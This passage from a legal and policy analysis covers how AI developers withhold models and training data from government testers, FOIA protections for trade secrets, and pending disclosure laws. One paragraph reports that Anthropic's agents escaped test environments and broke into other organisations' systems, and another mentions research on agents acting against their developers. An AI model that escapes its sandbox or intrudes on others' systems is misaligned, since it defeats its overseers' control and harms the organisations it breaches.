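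Companies also worry about precedent. Ropes & Gray expected a voluntary scheme with many participants to become a standard that every developer would have to meet. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said the industry generally feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6, within a month of the order, made that fear look reasonable.

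The government that tests a model may also want to buy it, or may be in court with its maker. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on some military uses. A lawsuit followed, and a judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action. Defense One reports that the NSA had meanwhile obtained exceptions and was trying out Mythos for its own work. A separate directive in June had required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

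Because the same government may both test a model for safety and buy it for military use, a developer has reason to be careful even with an honest tester. For example, a safety test might measure what a model can do with its refusals removed. The result would help a safety agency judge the danger, but a military buyer could also use it to see what it would gain by pressing the company to remove those refusals. There is no public sign that officials have used test results this way, but a company's lawyers would still want a written promise that they won't.

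Developers that hold information back may still support official testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI for that role. This would suit OpenAI, which also wants a single national regime instead of a growing set of state laws, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid examination altogether.

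Critics reply that secrecy protects companies from scrutiny as well as from theft. An official who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a company is guarding a valuable method or hiding an embarrassing result. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the company withheld and from whom.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Its relaxed safeguards make it a strong candidate for outside testing. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI before release, although the company had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials reportedly saw the decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

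The government pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. But according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, there were reports by 25 September that OpenAI would also withhold its new model and that Anthropic had refused for the second time in a month. The position may since have improved. In a written answer on 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI was still on good terms with Anthropic and other developers and still tested leading models before their release, though he did not say which models (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

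Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published its article. Fear of theft or of rivals would be a weak explanation, because AISI had tested earlier Mythos models, apparently without taking custody of the weights, and Anthropic was already letting outside partners use the new one. Semafor also reported on 9 September that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, so the company was not refusing all outside examination.

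Pressure from Washington, or the expectation of it, seems a more likely reason for the refusal. Less than three months earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, and the company had promised American officials more early access to settle the matter. The framework may also prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raises this question in *The Many Open Questions*, but nobody outside the programme can answer it while the text stays secret. If the framework does prevent sharing, the refusal reflects American policy more than Anthropic's wish to protect its secrets.

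The critics still have a point about the effect on the overseer. AISI had recently published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The institute then could not check the next version before release. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing it for those findings, but an overseer that depends on invitations has to wonder whether it will lose access if it publishes a critical report.

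### The redactions in METR's assessment

The clearest example of a company withholding training details involves METR, a private California nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic gave it internal data and documents. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, with considerable uncertainty.

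Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR exercised this right at the beginning of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

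That reason is plausible, because evidence about how AI speeds up research is likely to include effective methods that a competitor could copy. The subject of the assessment probably explains the heavy redactions. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So developers can allow a fairly complete account of a risk when the account wouldn't help competitors copy their methods.

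Redaction still had a serious drawback in the later case. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but no other expert can examine it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

A second document, Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models, gives the critics stronger support. METR saw a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with that of the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly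 exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models at the time was low, but also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether they had crossed it would be almost useless to a rival, but a regulator would want to know. Competition is a poor excuse for omitting that uncertainty, which the public learned about only because Anthropic had let an outsider read the private text.

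The dispute over the redactions reached the British Parliament within a month. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, repeated that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

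Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. His stronger point was that showing the evidence to a committee in confidence is different from publishing it. White's argument about rivals explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence, but a committee that kept it secret would not help any rival. To refuse the committee on those grounds, Anthropic would need some reason to think that the evidence would leak.

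Anthropic may well have a good reason to withhold the full report. Byrne's letter does not specify who would read it, where the committee would store it or what would happen to it afterwards. A parliamentary committee has members from competing parties and normally questions people in public. But Anthropic could let a few members and a technical adviser read the full text on its premises, without taking a copy away. That would address most of the risk of a leak, and if the company refused that as well, Byrne's suspicion would be much harder to answer.

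## Trade secrets and the Freedom of Information Act

When an AI developer gives a US federal agency a confidential document, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The 1966 law requires federal agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information, protects most of what an AI company would give an overseer. It is less reliable for material the agency produces itself, such as test results.

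### One document's path through the law

FOIA applies only to agency records. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. If a developer sends CAISI a summary of a training run, including the settings, computing power and failed attempts, the summary becomes an agency record once it is in CAISI's files.

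A document probably wouldn't qualify as an agency record if a CAISI official had only read it on the developer's premises. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the health department had a right to the data but had never obtained it. The same reasoning should keep weights outside FOIA when an agency only uses a model on the company's machines. Any notes the official took would still be agency records.

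Anyone, including a rival developer or a foreign citizen, can request the summary without giving a reason. A 2002 amendment bars intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments or their representatives. The amendment applies to the NSA but not to CAISI.

CAISI would have 20 working days to answer a request, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but agencies often miss these deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. Such delays frustrate journalists, but they incidentally help developers, because training methods lose value as rivals catch up.

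Before releasing the summary, CAISI would have to warn the developer. Executive Order 12600 (1987) requires agencies to notify a company when they may have to disclose its confidential commercial information, and to consider its objections. A company that doesn't reply risks having its information released. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), a federal appeals case in the Ninth Circuit about reports on contractors' workforces, the department had asked the contractors whether they objected to disclosure. It withheld the reports of 4,141 contractors that objected and released the reports of all those that didn't object.

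CAISI would then decide which parts of the summary were exempt and release the rest. If the requester disagreed, they could appeal within the agency and then sue in federal district court. The judge makes a fresh decision, and the agency has to prove that each exemption applies. It normally does so with a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The judge can also read the records in private.

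The developer would have a harder time in court. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports on its workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't oblige it to, so a company can't use FOIA to block a release. It can, however, sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to overturn unlawful agency decisions. In such a "reverse FOIA" case, the judge usually considers only the material that the agency had in front of it. A developer that sends CAISI a vague objection may not be able to improve it later. (If the government had forced the developer to hand over the summary, the developer might also claim compensation for its lost value.)

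Chrysler's best argument was that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information that they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. A convicted official can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and loses their job. The Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Act directly, but can rely on it in a reverse FOIA case. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. So if the training summary falls within the exemption, CAISI normally can't choose to publish it.

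The Trade Secrets Act's maximum sentence of one year in prison is light for leaking the methods behind a frontier model. The Act also applies to a person "being" an officer or employee, so it is poorly suited to an official who leaves and then tells a new employer, a risk that worries Anthropic. The Economic Espionage Act covers anyone who steals a trade secret. It carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors have to prove intent.

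### What counts as a trade secret or confidential

The first of Exemption 4's two branches protects trade secrets, which the D.C. Circuit defined in 1983 more narrowly than ordinary commercial law does. The secret must be a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its products, and it must result from innovation or substantial effort. The settings for a training run should easily fit this definition, but the company's sales forecasts would not, because they aren't used to make the model.

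The second branch protects commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. "Person" includes companies but not the federal government. Most disputes have been about the meaning of "confidential".

For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing the information would cause the company "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

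The words "at least" left open whether information is still confidential if the government gave no assurance. The shops had received an assurance, so the Court didn't need to decide. A developer can avoid the problem by getting a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything. A developer that emails its records to an agency during an emergency, before anyone has discussed confidentiality, might have to argue in court that they are confidential.

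*Argus Leader* made it easier for agencies to withhold business information, but a 2016 amendment to FOIA makes it harder. The amendment, which did not apply to the older request in that case, allows an agency to withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the company's own commercial or financial interests. So an agency may again have to explain how a release would hurt the company. This would be easy for a current training method but harder for one that rivals had already published.

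A developer could reply that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the release, so the agency doesn't need to show harm. If courts accepted this argument, the 2016 amendment would have almost no effect on Exemption 4. The Ninth Circuit mentioned the question in 2025 but did not decide it, because it found that the records were not commercial.

Those records were 16,755 annual reports that listed how many people a contractor employed in each of ten job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The Labor Department argued that the figures revealed business capacity. For example, a security company with more guards can sell more hours of guarding. The court thought this connection too indirect. It held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Whether a release would damage the company does not affect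 whether the information is commercial.

Most of an AI developer's secrets would probably pass this test. Customers pay to use the weights, and training records describe how the company makes its product. The court also listed earlier decisions that treated customers' names and a product's health and safety record as commercial. The results of a company's own risk tests seem similar to that safety record.

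Documents about the company's staff are less certain to be protected. A list of the people who can access the weights doesn't describe a sale or a product, although a spy would find it very useful. The same is true of the number of people who work on safety. The court also rejected the argument that several years of reports together reveal more than one report alone, so its decision would not help developers who may want to argue that a rival could combine many harmless-looking facts into a valuable picture. The decision binds federal courts in California and other western states, and requesters who live in those states can sue there.

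FOIA has no general exemption for information just because it is dangerous. Agencies once used Exemption 2 to withhold such information, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). The Navy had refused to release maps and data about explosives at a base in Washington State, and the Court held that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters. Exemption 7 protects some records on safety grounds, but only if an agency compiled them for law enforcement. If a CAISI tester discovers a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, CAISI would need an exemption that rests on more than the danger of publishing it.

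### Classification and special statutes

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information. Judges usually defer to agencies about the damage a release would cause, and a company doesn't have to show that the information is commercial. President Obama's 2009 order limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an agency can classify its own test results but normally can't classify a file that exists only on a developer's servers.

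Classification can hurt the developer. Its engineers may lack the security clearance to read the findings about their own model, which would keep them from fixing the flaws identified.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted. It leaves out any that no court has considered, so a law's absence from the list doesn't mean it fails. Five statutes could matter for AI testing:

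| Statute | What it protects | Main limit | On the Justice Department's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Technology Transfer Act | Confidential business information from a partner in a cooperative research agreement, and some of the laboratory's own results | The agency and company must have this kind of agreement | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Information gathered under the Act, if the supplier asks for confidential treatment | The President can release it if secrecy is against the interest of national defence | Only for filings about foreign investment |
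| Export Control Reform Act | Information from licensing, reporting and enforcement | The Commerce Secretary can release it in the national interest | Yes, for licence applications |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government | Expires on 11 December 2026 | No |
| National Security Agency Act | Information about the NSA's functions, organisation and staff | Protects the agency's secrets, and the company's only incidentally | Yes |

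The law on cooperative research agreements would be the most useful for CAISI. It forbids the release of a partner's confidential business information. It also lets the agency withhold the results of the research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. This fills a gap in Exemption 4, which covers only information that an agency obtained from someone else.

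CAISI's agreements with developers may not take this form. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, but described the May 2026 ones simply as "agreements". It has used the stronger form elsewhere, requiring members of its AI safety consortium to sign cooperative research agreements. A memorandum of understanding can give a developer the assurance of privacy that mattered in *Argus Leader*, but only Congress can create an exemption.

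The law on sharing cyber threat data is the least dependable protection because it expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has missed the deadline twice. The law protects companies that share threat data from FOIA requests and some lawsuits, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the AI framework. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

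That renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry in September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding law has since extended the statute until 11 December. Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports a year-long delay in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech.

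The expiry clause still protects information that companies shared while the law was in force. Information shared during a gap is at risk, because companies can't know whether Congress will backdate the next renewal. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) cites Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that some organisations stopped sharing threat data entirely during the 2025 lapse.

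### Ways out that FOIA does not govern

A secret can leave an agency without any FOIA request. FOIA provides that its exemptions do not justify withholding information from Congress, so a committee could request or subpoena the training summary from CAISI. The committee might agree to keep it private, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debates and hearings, so a developer has to rely mainly on the committee's judgment to keep the summary secret. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned about it.

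A litigant can demand relevant documents through discovery from the agency as well as from the developer. FOIA's exemptions don't determine what a court may order. The judge weighs the need for a document against the harm of producing it, and can restrict access to lawyers and independent experts. Such an order would usually protect a training summary from competitors, but a few more people, at several law firms, would hold copies.

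Agencies can share material with one another. Staff at the receiving agency face the same federal penalties for unlawful disclosure, which gives the developer some protection. However, the second copy becomes a record of that agency, handled by its own FOIA office and stored on its own computers, which adds to the risk of disclosure. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring CAISI to ask before sharing anything.

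The Trade Secrets Act mostly doesn't apply to the employees of private contractors. If CAISI hires a company to run its tests, the developer's protection depends on the contract between them and on general laws against theft. American law has even less effect on foreign partners. Material that CAISI shares with Britain's AISI would come under British freedom-of-information law. That law exempts confidential and commercial information, but British officials and courts would decide how to apply the exemptions.

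### Three documents

Weights are the easiest case, because it is very hard to imagine a judge ordering an agency to publish the weights of a closed model. Even if the agency held a copy, a requester would first have to show that the file is an agency record. In 1998, a federal court in California held that videoconferencing software was not an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the Energy Department worked. Even if a court treated weights differently, they would probably count as both a trade secret and confidential commercial information. The developer keeps them private, the harm from releasing them is obvious, and no part of them is harmless to release.

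CAISI would probably release only parts of the 12-page training summary. It could withhold the settings and failed attempts as trade secrets, and the amount of computing power as commercial information unless the developer had already published the figure. It would have to release a paragraph copied from the company's website, and perhaps a table showing how many people worked on the run. The developer's main protection is the quality of its objections. If it marks every line as secret, including the paragraph from its website, CAISI and the judge have less reason to believe its claims about the rest.

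The government's own test report is the hardest case. Suppose CAISI tests the model on 500 hacking tasks, finds that it can complete 310, and uses the training summary to explain why. Exemption 4 protects the passages that repeat or paraphrase the developer's material. In 2010, however, the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply the exemption to details of emergency loans to private banks, because the Federal Reserve had generated those details itself. By the same reasoning, CAISI could not use the exemption to withhold the score, which it produced itself.

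The transcripts are harder to classify. A CAISI tester writes the prompt, and the developer's model, perhaps running on the developer's computers, produces the answer. A developer could argue that CAISI obtained the answer from the company, while a requester could argue that CAISI created it by running a test. No court appears to have decided which is right.

CAISI might still have other grounds for withholding its findings. Exemption 5 covers internal advice and drafts, but generally not a final decision or the reasons for it. If the tests were done under a cooperative research agreement, CAISI could withhold the score for up to five years. It could also classify the results, and if the NSA had done the work, the NSA's own statute would probably apply. Two agencies could therefore run the same test on the same model and have very different duties to publish the result. Before the tests begin,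 a developer concerned about disclosure should check the type of agreement and which agency will write the report.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The first big test of these rules for AI oversight concerns the government's own documents. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the unpublished framework for testing models before release. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

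The cyber director's office (ONCD) had little experience of such requests and had proposed its first FOIA rules only in March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). The office told Protect Democracy that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Three weeks after the requests, none of the four bodies had released anything or agreed to speed up its response, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The organisation sued on 1 September, arguing that Congress, investors and state lawmakers needed the information within weeks.

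The science office sent 132 pages within two weeks, nearly all of them redacted. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus published images of the first pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) writes that they showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were in the conversation. Marcus does not report which exemptions the office cited.

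The government's position became clearer on 30 October, in a letter from the cyber director's office on behalf of all four defendants. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. By then the organisation had narrowed its request. The government had found 30 relevant records, a total of 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index:

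| Record | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's claim under Exemption 4 is probably its strongest. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and courts have long treated customers' names as commercial information. Protect Democracy could reply that the messages record the government's decisions about who may use a model, and that the government did not obtain those decisions from anyone. It could also argue that a partner's name is no longer secret if the partner has publicly announced its access.

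The use of Exemption 1 for the framework is surprising because, according to the complaint, a White House official acknowledged on 3 August that it was unclassified while defending keeping it private. Either the official was mistaken or the government classified some of it later. President Obama's order allows an agency to classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official personally takes part in the decision. The government also sent the 28 messages to private companies, so if the messages are classified, it should be able to show that the recipients had permission to read them.

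The government's Exemption 3 argument looks weaker. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, whose FOIA protection covers threat indicators and defensive measures shared with the government. A framework the government wrote itself is neither of these on an ordinary reading, and a list of customers doesn't describe a threat. If the courts accepted the government's broad reading, developers would gain useful new protection for anything they submit in connection with cybersecurity, but that protection would depend on Congress continuing to renew the law.

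Exemption 5 suits the draft executive order, which officials wrote before the President made his decision, much better than it suits the framework. The exemption protects communications within the government, and the complaint alleges that officials have shared the completed framework with selected AI companies. Those companies have their own interests, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that Indian tribes pursuing their own interests did not count as part of the government under the exemption.

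Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. If the case reaches a decision, the judge could check the index by reading all the documents, since the government found only 60 pages.

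## Laws and bills that compel disclosure

No American law specifically requires AI developers to give the federal government their weights. The government came closest in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report on their largest training runs. Developers had to disclose who held the weights, how the weights were protected and what their safety tests had found, but not the weights themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Members of Congress have since proposed four bills that would require some form of disclosure, but none had become law by early December 2026. The European Union and California already have disclosure laws in force.

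### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The programme would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and provide whatever "materials and information" the programme needed, which could include:

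- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- its "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a model
- detailed information about its training and architecture

The list only gives examples, so the main limit on a request is whether the programme needs the material. The duty also covers a company that has taken "steps to initiate a training run", so the department could ask for a half-trained model.

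A developer that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year's refusal would therefore cost at least

365 × $1,000,000 = $365 million

which is in the range that Bengio and colleagues give for developing a leading model. For the richest developers, the ban on release would probably hurt more than the fine.

The bill has no clause on where the department would keep the weights, who could see them, when it would delete them or what would happen if they leaked. It calls for classified testing, which would mean cleared staff and secure networks, but it doesn't require the department to keep its copy on such a network. It would also bring in outside assessors, and the Trade Secrets Act mostly doesn't cover their employees. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill has no provision for the leftover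 copies. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to guard the weights using its existing budget.

The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A developer might well hesitate to give its weights to the department drawing up those options.

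The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would put the Commerce Department in charge instead. Each would create a new regulator there, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in who would examine the models, which affects where a developer's secrets would go.

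The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The bill would also include civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December but had not introduced the bill, according to Targeted News Service.

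An evaluator who works inside a company can use a model and view its records there, so the government has less need to take custody of the weights. But the evaluator would still leave knowing a good deal. The draft would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development" of those models. To check compliance, evaluators would probably need to see how a company uses its computers and read the kind of training records that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported sharing in 2025.

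Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under that version, the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The organisations would send their reports to a new Under Secretary for AI Security.

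The July text covers confidentiality much more fully than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules that protect trade secrets and provide a secure way to submit reports, and could also set standards for how companies justify redactions. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports, which could put copies in as many as 50 more offices. An organisation applying for a licence would have to describe its test methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. It would not have to describe the security of its own computers, unless the Under Secretary added that requirement under a general power to make necessary rules.

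Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A company that refused to cooperate would presumably not get one, which is a stronger threat than most fines. Like FRONTIER, MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations.

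FOIA probably wouldn't cover documents that stay in a private organisation's files, but the Trade Secrets Act mostly wouldn't punish one of the organisation's employees for leaking them. A bill that relies on private examiners should therefore create its own offence of unauthorised disclosure.

The sponsors of all three proposals will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. If the President signed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its requirements would take effect 18 months later, in December 2028.

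### The European Union and California

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request the technical documents that a developer must already keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. For the evaluation, it can require access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

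The Commission's 2026 implementing regulation mentions weights, though Article 92 does not. A developer might argue that an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does. That argument would probably fail because the phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 is so broad.

Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

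0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request only the data it strictly needs, must protect that data with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it once it is no longer needed. The Commission may share confidential information, including material from American companies, with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it secret.

The Act sets no fine for a leak by the Commission, but the EU's founding treaties require officials to keep business secrets even after they leave their jobs. This covers departing officials better than the American Trade Secrets Act does. A company could also sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach, a loss, and that the breach caused the loss. If someone stole the weights, the company might struggle to prove that the thief took the Commission's copy rather than the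 company's.

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires much less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with laws in New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not require them to give the state any weights, code or training data.

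A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years, which preserves the evidence if the attorney general later sues. Summaries of internal risk and reports of serious incidents are exempt from California's public-records law. The state office that receives them must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, but it may pass the incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

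SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts any unauthorised access to the weights. This broader definition covers espionage better, because a foreign laboratory could copy a model and use it for years without injuring anyone.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
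| What an overseer can demand | Code, training data, weights, training details | Documents and information, then access to the model, including weights | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports |
| Rules for keeping it | None | Adequate cybersecurity, deletion after use | Internal-risk summaries limited to staff who need them |
| Penalty for refusal | At least $1 million a day and a ban on release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
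| Specific penalty for a leak by the overseer | None | None | None |

All three texts punish companies that withhold information but rely on other laws to punish officials who leak it. This imbalance matters most in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let a department collect everything without any rules for protecting it, and least in California, where the state never receives the most valuable secrets.

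### The constitutional limit

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The leading case applying the clause to trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It submitted the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register the pesticides, which it could not legally sell otherwise. Monsanto objected when the law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products.

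The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause. Whether the government had taken them depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The pesticide law had changed twice, so the Court divided the submissions into three periods:

- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act already existed, but the Court held that it gave no assurance against use of the data within the agency. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so there was no taking.
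- From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets. The law then barred the agency from publishing them, or from using them for a competitor's application without the owner's consent. If the agency broke that promise, it took Monsanto's property.
- After 30 September 1978, the law gave companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. It then let competitors rely on the data, generally in return for payment during the first 15 years, and allowed the agency to publish most health and safety data. Monsanto knew these terms and still chose to submit its data in exchange for registration, so there was no taking.

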